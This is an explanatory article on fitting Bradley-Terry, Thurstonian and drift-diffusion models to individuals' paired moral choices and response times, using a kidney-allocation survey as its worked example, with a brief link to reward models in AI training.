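# Modelling individual moral judgements from paired comparisons and response times

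## What data do these models start from?

Researchers who want a mathematical description of a person's moral views often begin with paired comparisons, which are questions that ask the person to choose between two options. The psychometrician L. L. Thurstone gave the method a statistical basis in 1927 and used it to measure attitudes and values as well as physical sensations. Researchers now ask one person a few hundred such questions, record each choice and usually the time it took, and then look for a formula that reproduces the answers. The two standard formulas are the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the choices, and the drift-diffusion model, which also uses the response times. A good deal of the evidence on how well either describes individual moral judgement comes from a single task, in which people decide who should get a kidney.

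### The kidney task

A donated kidney is often compatible with more than one patient on the waiting list, so someone must choose who receives it. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) studied this choice with an online survey in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. On each screen, participants saw two fictional patients, A and B, side by side and were asked which of them should receive the only available kidney. The larger of the survey's two studies described each patient by five features: the years of life a transplant would add, the number of elderly dependents, the years already spent on the waiting list, the hours per week the patient could work after the transplant, and obesity level.

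A session contained 60 of these questions, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. For most questions the software drew the feature values at random, and it also shuffled the vertical order of the features. Two questions in every session were attention checks, in which one patient would supposedly lose life by having the transplant. The researchers discarded any session with a failed check. Of the 82 people who signed up for the larger study, 52 answered at least 300 questions, the minimum for the analysis.

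The choices were hypothetical, but the instructions described their consequences in stark terms. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) describes what appears to be the same survey. Participants read beforehand that the patient they chose would very likely have a successful operation, and that the other would probably stay on dialysis and die within a year.

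A simplified pair will serve as the running example from here on. Patient A would gain 20 years of life from the transplant, has no dependents and has waited 3 years. Patient B would gain 10 years, has one dependent and has waited 5. Suppose a participant looks at this pair for 7 seconds and picks A. In the researcher's file the whole episode becomes one row:

| participant | l_lifeYearsGained | r_lifeYearsGained | l_elderlyDep | r_elderlyDep | l_yearsWaiting | r_yearsWaiting | secElapsed | chosen |
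|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

The entries are invented, but all the column names except the participant number are ones that Sheraz and colleagues list. The prefixes *l* and *r* mark the left and right patients, and a 1 in the last column here means the participant chose the left patient. Their file also has columns for the differences between the patients, which for this pair are +10 years gained, −1 dependent and −2 years waiting.

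Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, write each row of data as (x₁, x₂, r), where x₁ and x₂ are the lists of feature values for the two options and r is 1 if the person chose the first and 0 otherwise. A drift-diffusion model needs the response time as a fourth entry. The models receive no other information about the decision, such as any reasons or doubts the participant had, or a strong feeling that the question was unfair.

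### From rows to utilities

Both models use such rows to describe what someone values by assigning each option a utility, a number that represents how strongly the person favours it. In allocation tasks, researchers also call it a priority score. The simplest method multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Suppose that for participant 14 each year of life gained is worth 0.3 points, each dependent 0.6 and each year of waiting 0.2. Patient A then scores 6 + 0 + 0.6 = 6.6, and Patient B scores 3 + 0.6 + 1 = 4.6. The utility gap, meaning one option's utility minus the other's, is 2.0 in favour of A.

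People don't always follow their sums. Participant 14, whose sums favour A, may choose A on Monday and B on Thursday, with nothing about the patients changed. Noise is the part of a choice that the model treats as random rather than as an expression of value. A slip of the mouse and a sincere change of mind both count as noise if the model has no other way to account for them. Because of noise, the model has to estimate the probability that this person will choose A over B. Each row records only a 1 or a 0, so estimating that probability precisely takes many rows.

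Response time is the number of seconds a person takes to answer, including the time spent reading the screen and comparing the patients. In the kidney survey, the median was between 5 and 7 seconds for the six questions that Boerstler and colleagues repeated throughout the larger study. The longest time that Sheraz and colleagues report for their second data set is 2,679 seconds, or about 45 minutes, and the participant was presumably not considering the question for all of that time. Boerstler and colleagues dropped every answer whose time was more than three standard deviations from the mean. Some rule of this kind is unavoidable, and it matters more for a model that must account for response times than for one that doesn't use them.

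To test a model, researchers set some of the answers aside, fit the model to the rest, and calculate the share of the set-aside choices it predicts correctly, called the held-out accuracy. They use separate answers for the test because a flexible enough formula can reproduce almost any set of answers it was fitted to, including the random variation in them. Cousins and colleagues, who reanalysed the kidney data, fitted each person's model to a random 70% of that person's answers and tested it on the other 30%, then repeated the split 20 times. In the larger study they had around 330 usable answers per person, so each test covered roughly a hundred choices. On a task with two options, guessing scores about 50%.

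### Why fit one person at a time?

A model fitted to everybody's pooled answers may describe nobody, even though pooling would give far more data. Participant 15, for example, gives 0.1 points for each year of life gained, 2.6 for each dependent and 0.2 for each year of waiting. With these weights, Patient A scores 2.6 and Patient B 4.6, a gap of 2.0 in favour of B. Participant 14 clearly prefers A. Averaging the two participants' weights gives both patients a score of exactly 4.6, which predicts no preference between them, although both participants have a clear one.

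One of the repeated questions in Boerstler and colleagues' survey resembles the running example, with differences in obesity and working hours added. Over all participants, 53% of the answers favoured the patient who resembles B and 47% the one who resembles A. Individuals were much more consistent, giving their own more frequent answer 86% of the time on average. Someone who tossed a coin at each of twenty showings would average only about 59%. Much of the near-even split therefore came from people who disagreed with one another rather than from people who had no view.

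The differences go beyond the size of the weights. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty members of the public about the same kind of decision. Many wanted to give some priority to patients with dependents, or as one put it, to "the life that is supporting other lives". Three of them cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Others thought the feature irrelevant, or unfair to people without children. They also disagreed about waiting time, which some read as a sign of urgency and others as a place in a queue. Four counted it only once it reached about five years, because they had heard in the briefing that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. For them, Patient B's five years would count and Patient A's three would not, and a model that awards a fixed number of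 points per year cannot represent that.

To measure how much people differ across all possible questions, Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant and compared the models' predictions on all 5.76 million pairs of patients that the larger study's features allow. The predictions for two participants matched on 73% to 78% of pairs on average, depending on the type of model. For the two least similar participants, they matched on about half, the rate expected by chance.

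Sheraz and colleagues, however, found that a single model trained on everybody's answers predicted choices about as accurately as separate models did. With one algorithm, the pooled model scored 91.5% against 91.9% in the first data set and 90.9% against 89.9% in the second. This is weaker evidence for pooling than it seems. Their list of inputs includes participants' characteristics, such as age, politics and religion, so the pooled model had some information for distinguishing between people. Most of the questions also used random patients, and many random pairs are probably easy ones on which nearly everyone agrees. A pooled model can do well on those and still be useless for the contested pairs. High accuracy across a group also doesn't show what any one participant cares about, which is what a model of individual judgement is supposed to recover.

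### Choice, judgement and reflective judgement

When participant 14 picks Patient A, the row records a click on one side of a screen. Someone who fits a model to the row usually wants to know more, perhaps which patient the participant thinks *ought* to get the kidney, or which they would choose after learning the relevant facts and thinking the case through. The click, the belief and the considered choice can all differ. A tired participant might click on A out of habit while believing that a patient with a dependent should come first. The same participant might give up that belief on learning that the dependent has three other relatives nearby.

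Boerstler and colleagues point out that their survey asked for a judgement about who *should* get the kidney, not whom the participant would give it to. The wording was not entirely consistent, since the confirmation window in the larger study read "You are about to give the kidney to Patient A" (or B). Participants could correct slips at that window, but for the repeated questions they went back to change their answer in fewer than 2% of cases, so simple misclicks probably account for little of the gap between act and judgement.

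Reflective judgements are harder to obtain. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would receive a kidney. Few people would treat that decision as the surgeon's considered view. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose fitting a model to the surgeon's own answers in hundreds of calmer cases, then correcting it towards what the surgeon would say if informed, rational and unbiased. The corrections would come from further experiments. Researchers could measure the effect of ignorance, for instance, by giving participants different amounts of information and comparing their answers. They could look for confusion by describing each patient with three, six or nine features and checking whether a feature's weight depends on how many others are shown. Sinnott-Armstrong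 and Skorburg admit that they had not tested all of this, and that it might be hard to distinguish confusion from a legitimate sensitivity to context.

Such corrections need data that the row above does not contain. Inferring a person's judgements from their choices already requires an assumption about noise. Inferring their reflective judgements also requires knowing how their mind would change. Four of the twenty people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed revised an opinion during a single conversation. Cousins and colleagues raise a related worry about their own models, which rule out certain inconsistencies by design. They ask whether an AI system built on such a model would follow the process people actually use or an idealised version of it.

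### Uses outside psychology

These models matter outside the laboratory because paired comparisons are also a standard way to teach AI systems what people want. Developers fit a reward model, which is a model of what people prefer, to people's choices and then use it to train or steer an AI system. For a chatbot, the two options are typically two answers to the same request, and developers usually turn the choices into utilities with the Bradley-Terry formula. Researchers have proposed the same procedure for explicitly moral questions, such as how a self-driving car should behave in an unavoidable crash and who should get a scarce organ.

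An early worked example is a kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 people to judge all 28 possible pairs of eight patient profiles, which differed in age, drinking habits and general health. They pooled the 8,092 choices and used the Bradley-Terry model to give each profile one score. The matching algorithm still arranged as many transplants as possible and used the scores only to break ties. Even so, in simulations it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one, whereas the unmodified algorithm treated all eight profiles alike. Freedman and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept and advised against using their numbers in a real exchange. They also cautioned against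 reading too much into the size of the scores. The top profile scored more than four times as high as the runner-up because participants very rarely passed it over, which does not mean that saving such a patient is four times as important.

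## What does the Bradley-Terry model assume about utility and noise?

The Bradley-Terry model converts a utility gap into the probability of a choice. If u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of Patients A and B for a particular person, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The probability of choosing A is one half when A and B have equal utility. As A's utility rises above B's, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. It is 0.731 for a gap of 1, 0.881 for a gap of 2 and 0.982 for a gap of 4. Participant 14's sums put Patient A 2.0 points ahead, so this participant should pick A about 88 of every 100 times the pair is shown.

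The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Under the model, the odds of A, P/(1 − P), equal exp(u(A) − u(B)). The logarithm of the odds is therefore the utility gap, and each additional point of gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

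### Utility as a weighted sum

When there are only a few options, researchers can estimate a separate utility for each, as Freedman and colleagues did for their eight patient profiles. Most patients in the kidney survey were random combinations of features that a participant might see only once, so researchers calculate each patient's utility from the features, usually as a weighted sum like participant 14's.

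A new participant, number 16, might give 0.1 points per year of life gained, 0.5 per dependent and 0.2 per year waited. Patient A (20 years gained, no dependents, 3 years waiting) scores 2.0 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.6. Patient B (10 years gained, one dependent, 5 years waiting) scores 1.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 2.5. The gap is 0.1, so the probability of choosing A is 0.525, close to a coin toss.

The differences between the patients give the same answer without the two totals:

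log-odds of A = 0.1 × (+10) + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.1

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The inputs here are feature differences, and there is no constant term. Boerstler and colleagues fitted this equation to each participant separately, and a feature had the same weight whichever patient it belonged to. When they compared a participant's sessions with one another, they also gave their logistic regression the raw features of each patient. That version is no longer a Bradley-Terry model, because it allows a year of life to count for more in Patient A than in Patient B.

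### Two routes to the formula

Many other curves also rise from 0 to 1. One argument for this one starts from noise. Suppose that whenever participant 16 looks at a patient, they sense the patient's utility plus a random disturbance, drawn independently each time and for each patient. They choose the patient with the higher sensed value. Suppose also that the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

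Write a for exp(u(A)) and b for exp(u(B)). Patient A wins if A's sensed value is some number x and B's is lower, so the probability is a sum over all possible x:

P(A over B) = ∫ a·exp(−x)·exp(−a·exp(−x)) × exp(−b·exp(−x)) dx

The part before the × is the density of A's sensed value at x, and the part after it is the probability that B's value is lower. Substituting t = exp(−x) turns the integral into ∫ a·exp(−(a + b)t) dt from 0 to infinity, which equals a/(a + b). Dividing top and bottom by a gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

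Hamilton and colleagues describe a justification for Gumbel noise from the 1960s, in which a sensation results from a great many small stimuli. If the sensation is the largest of them, its distribution usually tends towards a Gumbel, whereas if it is their average, the distribution tends towards a Gaussian, the ordinary bell curve. A participant who reacts to the single most striking thought about each patient would then have Gumbel noise, and one who averages many thoughts would have Gaussian noise. Paired comparisons can't confirm that the noise is Gumbel, because other noise distributions produce exactly the same probabilities for pairs, as Yellott (1977) proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. The Gumbel becomes the only distribution that fits the model when people also choose among three options.

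The other argument starts from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, and doesn't involve noise. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Suppose someone choosing among Patients A, B and C would pick them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If C drops out, the odds of A over B must stay at 5 to 3, so A's probability becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. Call each option's probability in the full set its strength. The probability of choosing A over B is then A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Taking the logarithm of each option's strength as its utility gives the Bradley-Terry formula again.

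The axiom has a well-known weakness with near-duplicates. Suppose A and B are exactly tied and a third patient arrives who is identical to A. The axiom gives all three patients a probability of one third, so B's chance falls from a half to a third because A has a double. A participant who decides first which *sort* of patient should get the kidney would leave B at a half. Someone who answers only paired comparisons never faces that choice, but the axiom still constrains their answers, because the odds must multiply:

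odds of A over C = (odds of A over B) × (odds of B over C)

This rule is enough to derive the whole model, as the statistician I. J. Good noted in 1955. Suppose we take patient B as a reference and define each patient's utility as their log-odds of being chosen over B. The log-odds of A over C must then equal u(A) − u(C), because log-odds add when odds multiply. The rule is a strong assumption, and Cousins and colleagues build their own models of paired choice on weaker axioms.

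### Thurstone's Gaussian noise

Thurstone had described a similar process three decades before Luce. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began with the fact that one observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. He concluded that the observer's reaction to each item fluctuates around a most common value, and he took the fluctuations to be Gaussian. His law amounts to

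P(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / √(σA² + σB² − 2r·σA·σB) )

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve, σA and σB are the spreads of the fluctuations for the two items, and r is the correlation between them. The law allows for more than the Bradley-Terry model does. A confusing item can have a larger spread than a clear one. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both items at once, which makes r positive, and a contrast effect, in which one item's excellence makes the other look worse, makes it negative.

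Thurstone pointed out that if every pair had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than equations. He therefore set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. In Case V, the simplest, all the spreads are equal. If the correlation r is also zero, Case V differs from the Bradley-Terry model only in the shape of the noise.

The difference in shape is small. The table sets the Gaussian spread so that the two models agree at a gap of 1.

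| Utility gap | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone, Case V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.891 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.993 |

Distinguishing 0.881 from 0.891 with reasonable confidence would take roughly four thousand answers to a single question, and the kidney survey showed each repeated question at most twenty times. The models differ more at large gaps, where Gaussian noise leads participants to choose the less favoured patient less often. Even there, a participant with Gaussian noise who clicks at random once in fifty questions would choose the favoured patient with probability 0.983 at a gap of 4, which is almost the same as under Bradley-Terry. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar. Thurstone called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct", spaced it so that the fluctuations would be Gaussian,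 and suggested that others try different shapes.

What the noise represents also depends on whether the answers come from one person or many. Thurstone soon applied the method to a moral question, the seriousness of crimes. According to *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, he gave 266 students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he reported that 75.4% of them considered forgery more serious than bootlegging. The Bradley-Terry formula would convert that into a gap of 1.12. But like the near-even split in the kidney survey, that gap may largely reflect disagreement between people, whereas the noise in a model of one person has to come from that person's own wavering.

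### What would violate the assumptions?

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each patient has a single utility, which stays the same whoever the other patient is. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how much this simplifies the model. Freedman and colleagues' eight profiles form 28 pairs, which could in principle have 28 unrelated probabilities, but the model has only seven free parameters for them. The weighted sum is much simpler still, with five weights for all 5.76 million pairs in the larger kidney study. A participant violates the assumption if a patient's utility depends on who the other patient is, for instance if dependents matter only when both patients would gain about the same number of years. Four interviewees ignored waiting times below about five years, but each patient can still have a single utility for them, so the formula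 still works if a researcher replaces the number of years waited with a yes-or-no feature.

Choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two patients' utilities. Adding 100 points to every patient changes no probability, so choices can't show whether participant 16 thinks both patients have a strong claim to the kidney or neither does. In the weighted-sum form, the model also treats 25 years against 20 the same as 5 years against 0, other things being equal. Many people would disagree, because they think the first few years of extra life count for most. Boerstler and colleagues tried adding the patients' raw feature values to the differences and found mostly no improvement in fit. This gives the model some support, but the check would miss someone who discounts later years. They would discount those years for both patients alike, so linear weights on the two patients' raw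 years would still come out roughly equal and opposite.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the amount of noise is constant. A utility gap of 2 gives a 0.881 probability of choosing A whether the pair is simple or confusing, and whether it is the first question of a session or the sixtieth. If participant 14 tires towards the end and the noise doubles, a gap of 2 has the effect of a gap of 1, and the probability drops to 0.731. A model that assumes constant noise would fit the extra reversals with smaller weights.

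The model assumes that answers are independent of one another once the utilities are fixed. Researchers need this assumption to multiply the probabilities of single answers into the probability of the whole set, as *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) does for one decision-maker's comparisons. A participant violates it by favouring the longer-lived patient five times in a row and then picking the other one to even things up, or by recognising a question and repeating the earlier answer to stay consistent. To make repeats harder to notice, Boerstler and colleagues randomly switched the patients' sides.

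The model also assumes that position has no effect, so swapping the patients' sides should leave the probability of choosing A at 0.525. But if participant 16 has a bias that adds 0.3 points to whichever patient appears on the left, the probability of choosing A is 0.599 with A on the left and 0.450 with A on the right. A is then the more likely choice only when A is on the left. Random placement doesn't remove the bias, but it makes the two cases roughly average out. A researcher can also estimate the bias by adding a constant to the regression, as sports statisticians do for home advantage.

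The last assumption is that utility gaps add up across options. If A beats B with probability 0.731, and B beats C with probability 0.731, each gap is 1. The gap between A and C must then be 2, so A beats C with probability 0.881. Strong stochastic transitivity is a more general requirement: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. Thurstone's Case V also satisfies this requirement. The requirement sets only a minimum, whereas the Bradley-Terry model fixes the exact probability. In this example, a probability of 0.95 for A over C would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but contradict the model.

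Sensible people could easily break this requirement. If a Patient A+ were identical to A but would gain 21 years instead of 20, Participant 16 might choose A+ over A 99 times in 100, since A+ is better in one respect and worse in none. However, the participant chooses A over Patient B with probability 0.525, and would choose A+ over B only slightly more often. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the participant to choose A+ over B at least 99% of the time.

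A cycle is a more serious failure. Suppose someone always prefers the patient who is ahead on more features. Patient B has more dependents and a longer wait than A, so B beats A. Patient C would gain 15 years, has two dependents and has waited 1 year. C beats B on years gained and dependents, and A beats C on years gained and waiting time. No set of utilities can reproduce this cycle, a point Fang and colleagues illustrate with rock-paper-scissors. Experiments can test whether real moral choices contain cycles.

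### Fitting the weights

A researcher fits the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. In the row where the participant chose Patient A, that answer has a probability of 0.525 with participant 16's weights, 0.881 with participant 14's, and 0.119 with participant 15's, which favour B by 2.0 points. A computer calculates this probability for every row, adds up the logarithms, and adjusts the weights until the total stops rising. In this model, any local maximum of the total is also the global maximum, so the search can start from any weights.

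An answer to an exactly tied pair carries about fourteen times as much statistical information about the size of the gap as an answer to a pair with a gap of 4, because the second answer is almost certain in advance. A few hundred random pairs, many of them easy, can therefore give less precise estimates of the weights than you might expect. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. That condition matters because maximum likelihood also produces weights for people whose answers don't follow the model.

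The method cannot give finite weights for people who are perfectly consistent. Suppose a participant always chooses the patient who would gain more years, and the smallest difference they see is 5 years. A weight of 0.2 per year gives each of those closest choices a probability of 0.731. Doubling the weight raises it to 0.881, and doubling again raises it to 0.982. Every increase makes the recorded answers more probable, so the best weight is infinite. Statisticians call such data separable because some weighted sum predicts every choice correctly. This can also happen with more complicated rules. For comparison with their real participants, Boerstler and colleagues constructed an artificial one who looked first at waiting time and broke ties by elderly dependents, then years gained, obesity and working hours, in that order. A weighted sum can reproduce all of those choices, so that participant's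 weights would also grow without limit.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights. The ridge penalty, for example, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Fang and colleagues note that this penalty guarantees a single finite solution whatever the answers are. A Bayesian can reach the same estimate by assuming beforehand that very large weights are improbable.

A drawback of the penalty is that, for a consistent person, it also determines how large the weights are. Suppose a participant sees 100 pairs of patients that differ only by 5 years of life, and chooses the longer-lived patient every time. With a penalty of half the squared gap, the estimated gap is about 3.4 and the model predicts such choices with probability 0.966. With a penalty one tenth as strong, the same answers give a gap of about 5.2 and a probability of 0.995. Researchers can choose the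 penalty that best predicts held-out answers, but if those answers are just as consistent, a weaker penalty will always predict them better.

### Utility in units of noise

The Gumbel derivation quietly fixed the spread of the noise at a standard value. If the noise were s times as large, the formula would be

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))/s))

Multiplying all the utilities and s by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. Participant 16's weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 with s = 1 therefore make the same predictions as weights of 1, 5 and 2 with s = 10. The first set might describe a careful person who sees little difference between the patients, and the second a distracted person who cares a great deal about the differences. We could not distinguish these two people from paired comparisons, however many we collected. Yellott proved the corresponding result for Gaussian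 noise, whose mean, spread and correlation cannot be separately identified from the choices. Thurstone accepted this and used the spread of the noise as his unit of measurement.

Ratios between weights don't have this problem. In both versions of participant 16, one dependent is worth five years of life, or two and a half years of waiting. Comparing weights between people is riskier, because if one participant's weights are all twice another's, the first may care twice as much or may be half as noisy. Boerstler and colleagues rescaled each participant's weights so that their squares added up to 1, which puts everyone on a common scale and keeps the ratios. Rescaling also discards the fit's information about how consistent each participant was, so a utility gap computed from rescaled weights no longer gives the right probability in the Bradley-Terry formula.

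The same ambiguity arises when one person's weights change over time. If participant 16 gives less weight to dependents on Thursday than on Monday and the other weights stay the same, the ratios between the weights have changed, so the person is making a different trade-off. If all the weights have halved, the choices fit two explanations equally well: the participant has come to care less about the patients, or is choosing less consistently, for example after sleeping badly.

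## What does the drift-diffusion model add about response times?

Participant 14 took 7 seconds over the running example, but the fitted Bradley-Terry weights would be the same if the answer had taken 2 seconds or 20. The drift-diffusion model assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence about the two options over time and answers once the running total is large enough. The same few parameters therefore determine both which patient the person chooses and how long they take.

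*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) traces the model to a statistical procedure that George Barnard and Abraham Wald developed independently during the Second World War. To decide between two hypotheses, the procedure checks the evidence after every observation and stops as soon as one hypothesis is far enough ahead. For a given error rate, no other method needs fewer observations on average. Psychologists later applied the idea to human choices, often in tasks with a correct answer, such as whether dots on a screen are moving left or right. Researchers have no answer key for moral questions, so they use the person's own utilities instead. Evidence tends to favour the patient with the higher utility, and an "error" is a choice of the other patient.

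### One decision, step by step

Let x be the net evidence so far, with positive values favouring Patient A and negative values favouring Patient B. It starts at 0, and over each very short interval dt it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the drift, the average amount of evidence that arrives per second. The term dW is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance dt, and s sets the size of this noise. The person chooses A if x reaches the boundary +a first, and B if it reaches −a first. The decision time is how long x takes to reach either boundary.

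The units of evidence are arbitrary. *The Drift Diffusion Model* (Krajbich, 2026) explains that multiplying v, a and s by the same constant changes none of the predictions, so researchers have to fix one of the three, usually the noise, s. The running example uses s = 1, a boundary of a = 2, and a drift equal to a quarter of the utility gap. Participant 14's gap of 2 in favour of Patient A therefore gives a drift of 0.5.

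In one hundredth of a second, this drift adds 0.005 to the evidence, while the noise typically moves it by about 0.1 in either direction, so at first the noise hides the drift almost completely. The drift matters more over time because it always pushes the same way, while the random movements partly cancel out. Over 4 seconds, the drift adds 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.

The recorded response time also includes non-decision time, which is the time a person takes to take in the question and make the response. For a single word or picture, this may be a fraction of a second. A kidney question shows ten feature values, so reading takes much longer, and participants presumably start weighing the patients before they finish reading. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that researchers often treat non-decision time as a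 constant in visual tasks, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks. If participant 14's non-decision time is 3 seconds, the decision behind the 7-second answer took 4 seconds.

### Formulas for choice and mean time

When the evidence starts at 0, two short formulas give the probability of choosing A and the average decision time:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

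The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, and tanh(x) is close to x when x is near zero. As the drift approaches zero, the mean decision time therefore approaches a²/s², which is 4 seconds in the example.

A simplified version of the process explains the choice formula. Suppose participant 14's evidence moves 100 times a second, by 0.1 each time, with probability 0.525 of moving towards A and 0.475 towards B. To reach A's boundary, it needs 20 more steps towards A than towards B. Switching the direction of every step in a sequence that ends at A gives a sequence that ends at B and takes the same time. The sequence ending at A is always more probable than its opposite by a factor of (0.525/0.475)²⁰, or about 7.4. The odds of choosing A are therefore about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.881. As the steps get smaller and more frequent, the log-odds approach 2av/s².

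The mean time can be calculated from the average evidence at the moment of choice. The evidence is then +2 with probability 0.881 and −2 with probability 0.119, so it averages about 1.52. Noise contributes nothing on average, so all of this comes from the drift. The drift adds 0.5 units per second, which gives a mean time of 3.0 seconds.

| Utility gap | Drift | Probability of choosing the favoured patient | Mean decision time (seconds) |
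|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.525 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.731 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.982 | 1.9 |

Close choices take longer, but the effect is modest. As the choice probability rises from near 50% to near 100%, the mean decision time only halves. With 3 seconds of non-decision time added, the mean response time falls from 7.0 to 4.9 seconds.

Individual decision times vary much more than these averages do. At a gap of 2, half of participant 14's decisions would take less than 2.4 seconds and one in twenty would take more than 7.7 seconds. Bogacz and colleagues describe this long tail of slow responses as a robust feature of human performance.

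### The Bradley-Terry model inside the diffusion model

The probabilities in the table are the same as the earlier Bradley-Terry probabilities because the choice formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula if we call 2av/s² the utility gap. Sawarni and colleagues note that the match is exact once response times are ignored. With a constant boundary and a drift proportional to the utility gap, the two models therefore allow the same patterns of choice. Comparing them on choices alone can reveal a difference only if the response times have led to better estimates of the weights.

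This is also a third way to derive the Bradley-Terry formula, and it uses Gaussian noise, as Thurstone did, rather than Gumbel noise. The stopping rule produces the Bradley-Terry curve. If the researcher instead demands an answer after exactly T seconds, and the participant picks whichever patient the evidence favours at that point, Bogacz and colleagues' formula gives P(A over B) = Φ(v√T/s), which is Thurstone's Gaussian curve.

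The stopping rule also affects how often people's choices match their own values. With a fixed deadline of 3.05 seconds, participant 14 would choose A about 81% of the time. When free to stop at a boundary, the participant still takes 3.05 seconds on average but chooses A 88% of the time, because decisions with clear early evidence end sooner and leave more time for the difficult ones.

### Caution can look like a stronger preference

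Suppose participant 14 compares two patients who are identical except that one has waited five years longer. At 0.2 points per year, the gap is 1 point and the drift is 0.25. With the usual boundary of 2, the participant chooses the longer-waiting patient with probability 0.731 and takes 3.7 seconds on average.

Later, the participant decides to be more careful and doubles the boundary to 4. Their values have not changed, so the drift is still 0.25, but the probability rises to 0.881 and the mean decision time to about 12.2 seconds. A researcher who saw only the choices would estimate a gap of 2 and conclude that each year of waiting was worth 0.4 points. All the other weights would appear to have doubled too.

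*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) makes the same point algebraically. If the drift is a weighted sum of feature differences, fitting the model to choices alone is a logistic regression that estimates the weights multiplied by the boundary. Large Bradley-Terry weights, which could already mean strong values or little noise, could therefore also mean caution. Response times help here because a cautious person with a small gap is much slower than a less cautious person with a large gap. In this example, the two would have identical choice probabilities but average 12.2 and 3.0 seconds.

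A change in caution doesn't affect the ratios between weights as long as the boundary is the same for every question, but in moral choices the boundary may vary. If participant 14 becomes more cautious whenever a patient has dependents, those choices will be more consistent, and a model fitted to choices alone will tend to overestimate the importance of dependents relative to waiting time.

Comparisons between people have the same problem. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume that everyone has the same boundary, which they say amounts to assuming equal Bradley-Terry noise. That assumption may not hold in online surveys. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, gave polls about topics such as films and musicians to 42 supervised students and 164 unsupervised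 online workers. The online workers answered faster (2.1 seconds on average, compared with 3.2) and chose the less popular item more often (30% of the time, compared with 21%). Wang and Zaman attribute this to lower engagement. A lower boundary would produce the same pattern, although how often people chose the less popular item also reflects differences in taste within each group.

### What could contradict the model?

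With response times, a researcher can test the model's predictions. The basic version assumes that drift is constant during a decision. In the kidney task, someone might first read the years gained, which favour Patient A, and two seconds later notice that only Patient B has a dependent. The evidence would then switch from favouring A to favouring B, but a constant drift averages over this change. The assumption is more plausible for judgements about moving dots, which Bogacz and colleagues describe as taking hundreds of milliseconds, than for a question that takes 5 to 7 seconds.

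The basic model also assumes that the boundary stays constant, both during a decision and from one question to the next. This assumption fails if a participant hurries through the last ten questions of a session.

Drift must also be proportional to the utility gap, so that a gap of 4 produces evidence four times as fast as a gap of 1. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* relaxes this assumption in a study of choices between items that participants had rated. It raises the difference in value to a power estimated from the data. If the power were one half, a gap of 4 would produce evidence only twice as fast as a gap of 1, and the choice probabilities would no longer follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the original utilities.

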